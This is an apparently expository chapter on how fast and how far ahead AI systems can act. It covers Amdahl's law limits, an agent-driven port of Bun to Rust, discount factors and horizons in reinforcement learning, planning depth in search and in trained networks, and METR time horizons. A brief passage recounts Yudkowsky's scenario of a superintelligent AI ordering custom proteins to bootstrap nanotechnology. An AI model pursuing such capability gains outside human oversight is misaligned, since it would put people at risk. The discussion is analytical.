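Amdahl's law treats the share of work spent waiting as fixed, but the main disagreement is over how far intelligence can shrink it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that experiments, missing data and human institutions will hold back even very capable AI. He thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of these obstacles, for instance by using laboratory methods in place of slower animal trials. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology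 and medicine to fit into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. This is the most that Amdahl's law allows when a tenth of the work is waiting, so even this optimistic forecast assumes that substantial delays remain.

Yudkowsky argues that most research today is limited by researchers rather than instruments. Many laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, while nobody would leave a particle accelerator idle overnight. This is good evidence about research at its present speed, but much weaker evidence about research at 50 times that speed. A laboratory that is open eight hours a day can triple the use of its instruments by running around the clock. To go beyond that, it needs more or better instruments.

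He expects investment to go to whatever is holding progress back, so a fast-thinking AI would work on faster sensors and manipulators. He concedes that building them takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so he looks for a shortcut that relies on thought alone. In 2013 he suggested that if an AI could predict how proteins fold, it could order custom proteins by email, and molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon.

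Part of this has since been tested. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky meant has not followed. He was describing a superintelligence that would also do the designing, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that removing one intellectual obstacle may leave many other obstacles, including slow laboratory work.

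Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a key factor in rapid AI self-improvement, and expects more from better algorithms. He also thinks that an AI might spend most of its time waiting for the physical world and still finish quickly by human standards. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human could do about 8,000 years of human thinking during a three-day wait for a laboratory order.

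Many experiments in AI research are themselves computations, so the scarce resource is computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of it. One of their two models implies that it can, but the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, implies the opposite. We can't tell from the data which is right, and how much AI researchers could speed up their own field depends heavily on the answer.

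### A year's work in eleven days

Software should be close to the best case for a fast optimizer, because programs can be written, run and tested without physical work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented example. Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate the 535,496 lines of code. The translation was finished and merged in 11 days and cost about $165,000.

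The work ran in about 50 *workflows*, which are scripted loops of AI agents. Typically one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the port roughly 33 times faster in calendar time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

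Writing the code took up little of the 11 days. According to Sumner's hourly log, the agents added about 796,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of writing, and the final version has about a million. None of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, then getting the program to start, and then testing it on six platforms. If the agents had written the first draft instantly, the port would still have taken about ten days.

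The agents' total output also suggests that writing speed was not the main constraint. They produced 690 million tokens before the merge, an average of about 11 per second for each of 64 agents over 11 days. Epoch AI assumes at least 35 per second for an ordinary user in its estimate of computing demand. The agents also had to read code and wait for tools, and there were probably fewer than 64 of them for much of the time. Sumner had also forgotten to raise the limit on disk access, so one slow search could freeze the machine for minutes, and stress tests crashed it several times.

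The task was easier to speed up than most because the agents were translating an existing design and had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all now fixed. The result still works in practice. Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

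People took longer to trust the new code than the agents had taken to write it. The port took 11 days. Sumner was confident enough to merge it on 14 May but not to release it, and 11 rounds of security review followed. Claude Code switched to the new version on 17 June. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, 55 days after the merge, the general release was still a preview.

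## What do discounting and a finite horizon do to an agent's choices?

A fast agent can still be short-sighted if its discount factor, written γ, is low. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size, and the agent tries to maximize the *discounted return*:

discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and about 3.5 if ten steps away. At γ = 0 only the current reward counts, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference.

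### The effective horizon

Discounting has no sharp cut-off, because a reward's weight shrinks with delay but never reaches zero. To express how far ahead a discounted agent looks, researchers usually add up all the weights:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S = 1 + γ + γ² + … by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1, and S = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon. A discounting agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same return as an undiscounted agent that receives 1 per step for 1/(1−γ) steps and then nothing.

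The *half-life* is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as it would now:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (−ln γ) steps

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Share of total weight beyond the effective horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% | 4,603 |

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) calls the effective horizon a rule of thumb for the point beyond which rewards have little influence. The rule is rough, since more than a third of the total discount weight lies beyond that point.

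A large reward can also affect a choice from well outside the effective horizon. Suppose an agent can have 1 now or 10 after 20 steps. The two are worth the same when 10γ²⁰ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.891. At γ = 0.88 the later reward is worth 0.78, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 1.22, so the agent waits, although the reward is twice as far away as the effective horizon of 10 steps. With γ = 0.9, the agent would wait up to 131 steps for a reward of a million.

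### Acting faster shortens the horizon

The discount factor applies per step, so its effect in clock time depends on how long a step lasts:

horizon in clock time = length of a step ÷ (1−γ)

An agent that acts ten times as often with the same γ looks a tenth as far ahead in time. For example, a robot controller with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is ten seconds if it makes ten decisions a second. If an engineer installs a faster processor and the controller makes 100 decisions a second, those 100 steps last only one second.

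Tallec and colleagues correct for this by raising γ to the power of the step length. In the example, the faster controller's γ becomes the tenth root of 0.99, about 0.999, which restores the ten-second horizon.

The correction preserves the horizon, but learning still gets harder as the steps get shorter. *Q-learning*, a common method, estimates the return that follows each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second barely changes the total return, so small errors in the estimates can put the actions in the wrong order. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences between actions vanish as the steps get shorter, and in their experiments standard versions of the method failed. They instead learn those differences separately, scaled up to compensate for the short steps.

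*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, so a discount factor γ of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about 180 seconds. When the developers continued training a skilled version with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains were smaller at the long end.

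### Fixed and receding horizons

Without discounting, an endless task can have an infinite total, so good and bad performance can get the same score. A robotics textbook from the University of Illinois gives the example of a controller judged by its squared error added up over all time. The total is infinite whether the controller is permanently off by 0.01 or by 1.

One solution is to discount, and the other is to stop counting at some time T and add a *terminal cost*, a penalty for ending in a bad state. Without the terminal cost, a controller could run a machine so hard that it broke just after T and incur no penalty for the damage.

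A horizon that ends on a set date is *fixed*, and the agent looks less far ahead as the date approaches. A *receding* horizon always lies the same number of steps ahead, which can lead an agent to postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that can collect a reward only once, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent considers only the current step and the next. It waits at the first step because 2/3 is more than 1/2, and at the second because 3/4 is more than 2/3. Since the next reward is always larger, the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never collects anything.

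An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10/11. A discounted agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because after that the payment grows too slowly to offset the discounting.

Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have a receding horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this seldom causes them serious problems, presumably because few games reward postponement in this way.

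An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. If it expects to wait at every odd step and collect at every even one, no single self gains by deviating, and the agent gets 2/3 at the second step. Collecting at odd steps and waiting at even ones is equally stable but yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter see the existence of more than one stable plan as another reason to choose a discount function that avoids the inconsistency.

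### Why some agents abandon their plans

An agent is *time-consistent* if it carries out its earlier plans unless it learns something new. An agent that discounts exponentially, by powers of γ, is time-consistent. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting in 1937 as a model of how people value the future, but he did not claim that rationality requires it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes him stressing "the arbitrariness of these assumptions".

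In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Under exponential discounting, a reward three steps later than another has γ³ times the other's weight, however far away the two are. Under any other rule, this ratio changes at some point as the rewards approach.

Many experiments suggest that people and animals discount *hyperbolically*, with weights that fall steeply at first and then more slowly. Take the weight 1/(1+t) and a choice between 10 at a delay of 10 steps and 15 at a delay of 13:

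10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and 15 ÷ 14 = 1.07

The agent plans to wait for the 15. Ten steps later the 10 is available immediately, and the 15 is still three steps away:

10 ÷ 1 = 10 and 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75

Now it takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new. Its preference switches when the smaller reward is five steps away. An exponential discounter with γ above 0.874 waits for the 15 at any distance. Lattimore and Hutter report the same pattern in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

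Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights on future dates keep the same proportions to one another throughout its life. An agent with a fixed lifetime meets this condition because, at every age, it gives a weight of 1 to each date before the end and 0 to each later date. A receding horizon makes an agent time-inconsistent, since a date just beyond the horizon has a weight of 0 now and 1 a step later.

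Time-consistent agents can become more far-sighted as they age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses a discount function of this kind. Suppose a reward at age t has a weight of 1/t². When an agent is 100 steps old, the weights from then on add up to about 100 times the current one, so its effective horizon is about 100 steps. At age 1,000, its horizon is about 1,000 steps.

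### Discounting as a chance of termination

γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of being shut down or destroyed at each step, so it collects rewards for 100 steps on average, which is its effective horizon. An agent that doesn't discount but faces this risk makes the same choices as one that discounts and faces no risk.

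This reading assumes a constant and known risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result by Peter Sozou about agents that are unsure how dangerous their environment is. If the possible risk levels follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving until time t is:

survival probability = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

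This is the hyperbolic weight, which falls more slowly later on because an agent that has survived for a long time is probably in one of the safer environments. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic preferences need not be irrational.

That conclusion applies to the agent's preferences at the start, but it doesn't justify the later change of plan. With k = 1, an agent that has survived ten steps has evidence that the risk is low. Its chance of surviving three more is 11/14, or 79%, so the 15 is worth 11.8 and the agent still waits. The reversal occurs only if the agent ignores this evidence and returns to its initial estimate of a one-in-four chance of surviving three steps.

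Fedus and colleagues also trained agents to estimate returns for many values of γ at once, then combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Learning several horizons together often improved performance on Atari games, even without hyperbolic discounting.

### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Some tasks, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse, have no natural end. An alternative objective for these *continuing tasks* is the *average reward*, the mean reward per step in the long run. It needs no γ and gives a step in the distant future the same weight as the current one. But an agent that wastes its first million steps can score as high as one that performs well from the beginning.

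A policy is *Blackwell-optimal*, a term named after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is the best policy for every discount factor γ between some critical value and 1. Such a policy also maximizes the average reward, but if two policies differ only in when they earn the same reward, Blackwell optimality ranks the earlier one higher. In the choice between 1 now and 10 after 20 steps, waiting is Blackwell-optimal because it is better for every γ between 0.891 and 1.

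Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting is ill-suited to continuing tasks when an agent uses *function approximation*. Such an agent computes its actions with something like a neural network, which cannot represent every possible policy, instead of looking them up in a table with an entry for every state.

The argument starts from the standard definition, under which the best policy has the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent has a complete table, with an entry for each state, but usually doesn't with function approximation. For example, a data centre's cooling controller may be too simple to tell morning from evening. If one setting gives a higher return from the morning states and another from the evening states, neither is best by this definition.

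Averaging the returns over all states would produce a single score, but somebody has to decide how much each state counts. Counting only the starting states makes little sense if the agent may never return to them. The natural choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it, and then γ drops out:

average reward = (1−γ) × discounted return, averaged over the states the agent visits

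If the starting state is drawn from the policy's long-run distribution of states, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward at each step is the policy's average reward. The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the discounted return by (1−γ) gives the average reward. The ranking of policies is therefore the same for every γ.

Ordinary algorithms, however, choose the action with the highest discounted return in the current state instead of maximizing this score, so their choices do depend on γ. In an example from Naik and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. An agent with γ below about 0.87 chooses the first. If both actions lead back to the same choice equally quickly, the agent repeatedly gets half the reward it could.

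Raising γ towards 1 would solve this in theory. Naik and colleagues object that most algorithms become unstable as γ nears 1, and that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that the approach works best when one action is clearly better than the rest. Over a long horizon, this difference can become too small for an approximate method to detect.

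The argument is sound, but the title of the 2019 paper overstates it. Any fixed weighting of the states turns discounted reinforcement learning into an optimization problem, and Naik and colleagues concede that such a weighting could be useful in some applications. But they argue that the only weighting a continuing task supplies is the one that makes γ irrelevant.

### How developers set the horizon for language models

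Language models mostly avoid this difficulty because their training episodes end. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. In a typical episode, the model writes a response that finishes with an end marker, then receives a single reward, for instance for a correct answer. If each token counted as a step and γ were 0.99, a common value elsewhere, the reward for a 1,000-token answer would shrink to about 0.00004 of its size.

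Training software can use a discount factor (γ) below 1 even when the objective is undiscounted. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some developers set γ slightly below 1 only when they estimate how much each token contributed to the result. This reduces noise in the estimates and leaves the final reward undiscounted.

For models that act over many turns, developers also have to decide what counts as a step. It can be a token, a whole response or the entire interaction. GRPO, a popular training method, compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that developers who apply it to multi-turn tasks usually treat the whole interaction as one step. This fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly.

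To test the effect of discounting per turn, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ reduced the number of turns to about what binary search needs. Binary search halves the remaining range with each guess and never takes more than six, so heavier discounting led to the best strategy in this game.

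Discounting can also shorten a model's reasoning. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that for γ close to 1, the discounted score is approximately:

score ≈ p × (1 − (1−γ) × (L − 1))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers. If γ is close enough to 1, the more accurate policy is better, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. This ranking is another example of Blackwell optimality, here in a task that ends.

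The discount factor γ may have to be very close to 1 before an agent prefers a slower, more accurate answer. Suppose a model can reason for 400 tokens and be right 95% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer reasoning has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ per token is above about 0.9998. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 5,500 tokens, almost 14 times the length of the longer reasoning.

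In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. They had chosen the γ that gave the shortest responses without loss of accuracy in training, so the result shows only that a suitable γ exists. In a test with a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy.

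*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a drawback of lowering γ for the correctness reward. The model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

Even with γ set to 1, a model's horizon ends with the episode, because nothing that happens afterward affects its reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) limits the number of turns and scores the result once, at the end. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) also limits turns but includes a discount factor for each turn. Both set a fixed horizon in turns but not in clock time, since a single turn can start a program that runs for hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human judgements, says that discounting may become relevant again as models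 take more real actions in sequence.

### The training discount and what a system prefers

The discount factor, γ, is part of the training procedure, and a trained system does not necessarily value the future the same way. Developers often choose γ for practical reasons. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) recommends starting at 0.99 and tuning γ separately for each environment, because performance depends heavily on it. A lower γ can also protect a planning system from errors in its model of the world. OpenAI Five's developers wanted it to win matches that could last 45 minutes, but for much of training its effective horizon was about three minutes.

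The behaviour that training produces doesn't reveal γ either. Suppose two agents, one with γ = 0.95 and the other with γ = 0.999, are trained on the choice between a reward of 1 now and 10 after 20 steps. Both learn to wait. If the delay is then increased to 60 steps, the later reward is worth 0.46 under the first agent's training objective and 9.4 under the second's, so only the second objective still favours waiting. But the agents learned the same behaviour in the same situation, and what they do now depends on how each generalizes. An agent trained by Q-learning is more likely to follow its objective, because its estimates of future reward already include the discount.

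A limit on episode length similarly leaves open whether a model will care about what happens after the episode ends. A model trained on coding tasks of at most 100 turns might learn to pass the final tests and have no preference about anything afterwards. It might also learn to want working software, and so have a reason to care what happens to the code next month. Both dispositions can earn the same reward in every training episode, so we can't tell from γ or the episode length which one the model has acquired.

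## How far ahead do planning systems look?

A coding model may optimize for its software working next month but plan only a few steps before it acts. Its planning horizon is then at least a month, but its *planning depth*, the number of steps it explicitly works out in advance, is small.

A chess program may search only four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, while aiming at a checkmate 60 moves away. It does this with an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good a position is without searching further. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes the usual procedure, called *minimax*. The program scores every position it can reach at the chosen depth, then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest.

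Suppose move A allows two replies, worth 0.9 and 0.2 to the program, and move B allows two replies, worth 0.5 and 0.4. The opponent would choose the reply worth 0.2 after A and the reply worth 0.4 after B, so the program plays B.

A game-playing program needs less search depth when its evaluation function is better. Looking one move ahead would be enough if the function were perfect. A program that only counts pieces and searches four moves ahead will miss a trap that closes on the fifth.

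### What an extra move costs

If every position has 30 possible moves, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play at depth 4 and about 6.6 × 10¹¹ at depth 8. A machine that checks a billion lines a second takes less than a millisecond for depth 4, 11 minutes for depth 8 and 17 years for depth 12. A machine a thousand times faster can search only about two moves deeper in the same time, because 30² is 900.

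Programs avoid much of this work through *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines that cannot change the decision. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, pruning cuts the number of lines at depth 8 to about 1.6 million. The program can then search roughly twice as deep with the same effort, but the effort still grows exponentially with depth.

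Discounting makes it safer to stop early. If rewards lie between 0 and R, an agent that plans d steps ahead and ignores everything later overlooks at most:

γᵈ × R ÷ (1−γ)

With a discount factor γ, a search that stops after d steps can leave out up to a share γᵈ of the largest possible return. A search of 44 steps, enough to cover 99% of the weight at γ = 0.9, could leave out 64% of that return at γ = 0.99. An evaluation function at the end of the search can reduce the error further, since discounting also shrinks its errors by the factor γᵈ. Chess programs usually don't discount, so a misjudged position at depth 8 counts as much as one at depth 1.

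### Planning with an inaccurate model

Looking less far ahead can improve an agent's decisions as well as reduce computation. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study agents that estimate from limited data how the world responds to their actions, then plan with that estimate. They distinguish the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses for planning, γ. An agent can do better as measured by γ_eval if it plans with a smaller γ, which gives it a shorter horizon.

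The reason is overfitting. At γ = 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each state, so wrong beliefs about what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of beliefs, so errors in the data are more likely to make a bad policy look good.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss, assuming that the agent knows the rewards and has tried every action n times in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ:

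loss ≤ R × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's inaccuracy, and it grows with γ. More data reduces only the second term, so the best planning horizon gets longer as the agent learns.

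If we hold Π at its maximum, the bound is smallest when the horizon, 1/(1−γ), is proportional to √n, so an agent needs four times as much data to justify doubling its horizon. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, and with δ at 5%, a ten-step horizon would require about 11,000 trials of each action in each state.

The bound is far too cautious to use for choosing γ. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 random trajectories of ten steps each, an average of at most 25 trials of each action in each state. The best planning γ still averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps for an objective with a horizon of 100. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, as the theory predicts.

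These tasks probably favour short horizons, though. Each action leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so its effects mostly fade within a few steps. Short-sighted planning should lose more reward in a task where one early mistake ruins everything later. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and state transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

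A second experiment varied planning depth directly. The agent had an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps, but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each action. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. A deep search with few samples spreads them too thinly to compare the options well.

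The best horizon can also vary within a single task, because a model may be accurate in familiar states and inaccurate elsewhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets each state's horizon according to how much model error builds up around it, and reports that this makes learning more efficient.

### Games in which deeper search picks worse moves

Nau proved in 1980 that in infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random unless the search reaches the end of the game.

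*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tested this on two artificial games. Both are played on a board where each square belongs to one of the two players. The first player divides the board into vertical strips and keeps one, the second divides that strip horizontally and keeps one part, and they continue in turn until only one square is left, which decides the winner. In *P-games*, the owner of each square is independent of the others. In *N-games*, squares that stay together through more divisions are more likely to have the same owner. The evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares that belong to the player.

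For each game, Nau checked whether the search preferred a winning move to a losing one, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for 3,200 games of each kind, with seven turns and five choices per turn:

| Search depth | Correct choices in P-games | Correct choices in N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
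| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

At depth 6, the search was right every time in both games, because with one turn left the evaluation function no longer makes mistakes that affect the result.

The theoretical decline comes from ties. Suppose an evaluation function gives its top score to 30% of positions, independently of one another. With five moves to choose from, the program finds at least one top score 83% of the time. The opponent can avoid a top score unless all five replies lead to one, which happens 40% of the time. Two levels further up, the share is 66%, and after another two it is 98%. By then almost every move looks perfect, and the program has to choose at random.

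Neighbouring positions in an N-game have similar strength, so high scores cluster in the parts of the tree where positions really are strong. Chess resembles N-games in this respect, since one move usually changes little on the board. In 1980, Nau thought that looking further ahead did not lead to worse decisions in chess and checkers. But in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where it did in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Thinking Too Much* investigates the same effect in route-finding on maps from commercial computer games, where there is no opponent.

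These are exceptions, and deeper search has generally made chess programs much stronger. But a system that plans further ahead does not necessarily plan better.

### How much planning a task requires

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure of how much planning a task requires of a learner. This effective horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead the learner must search exhaustively if it uses random play to estimate what happens after that. It describes the task rather than the agent, and is different from 1/(1−γ), which is also called the effective horizon.

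Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of an episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the episode ends, repeats this m times, and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. If there are A actions to choose from and an episode lasts T steps, this takes about T² × Aᴴ steps of experience, where:

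H = the minimum, over all k, of (k + log_A m_k)

Here H is Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, and m_k is the smallest number of repetitions that lets GORP find the best policy at least half the time. For example, if a task has three actions and GORP needs 81 repetitions with k = 1, the sum is 1 + log₃ 81 = 1 + 4 = 5.

H can be small even when the reward comes late. Suppose every correct action earns 1 point. H is then small, and it stays the same if the agent receives all the points at the end, because the random playouts also run to the end. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, H is about as long as the whole episode. Random play almost never completes that sequence, so a correct first step looks hardly better than a wrong one.

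To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built tables of every state and transition for 155 tasks without randomness, drawn from Atari games, Procgen games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act perfectly by always choosing the action that works best if all later actions are random. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of these within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

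The number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number needed by PPO and 0.74 with the number needed by DQN, another standard algorithm. The best earlier measure reached 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, so they rank tasks much better than they forecast training time.

H also predicted whether PPO and DQN would solve a task at all, with 86% accuracy for each. This is less impressive for DQN, which solved 117 of the 155 tasks, so always guessing "solved" would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on these same tasks.

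Calculating H also requires the full table of a task, which nobody has for most real problems, and H does not account for generalization from one state to similar ones. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) partly address these limits in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* with an algorithm that uses neural networks and also handles chance. They made the tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. The algorithm matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never succeeded where both failed.

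### Look-ahead inside a trained network

A neural network can also learn to look ahead without anyone programming a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. With the engine's search switched off, the network has to choose each move in a single pass, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

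Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, they looked at the player's winning move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. The network stores separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, which let them replace a single square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position. This method is called *activation patching*.

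Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, the most sensitive square gave an average drop of only 0.55. The network's first move therefore depends on information tied to a move two turns later.

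Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program that read the network's internal state predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of program on an untrained copy.

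The puzzles favour look-ahead by design, so the result doesn't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers more than one line of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a program could read the seventh from the network's internal state only with low accuracy. The results depended heavily on the type of position. Patching the component that carries information backwards lowered the log odds by 0.73 when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved and the next move landed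 on a different square, but had a much weaker effect in other types of position.

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds a solution but loses it later in its computation. The paper attributes these failures to learned preferences that override look-ahead.

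Language models can also prepare for a word several tokens before they write it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The experiment covers planning over a single line of verse, so it doesn't show how far ahead such a model plans in a long task.

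### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have disputed for decades whether experts plan more steps ahead than novices. Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of planning depth, and many laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan far ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate difficulty, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a step-by-step search model to people's moves and estimated the search depth needed to produce them.

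Estimated planning depth increased with expertise and decreased under tighter time limits. The same player can therefore look further ahead in a slow game than in a fast one.

The human and machine figures are hard to compare. Van Opheusden and colleagues infer depth from the moves people choose, so their estimate depends on how well the search model describes human thinking. Jenner and colleagues intervened inside the network, but they measured how much one future move mattered, not how many positions the network had worked through. A chess network that is sensitive to the seventh move has not necessarily searched seven moves deep the way a person or a conventional chess program does.

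## How long a task can today's AI systems carry through?

A system that looks only a few steps ahead can still finish a long task if it keeps choosing sensible next steps and fixes its mistakes. The best-known measure of this ability is the *time horizon* used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

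### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. As a function of task length, the curve has this form:

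probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

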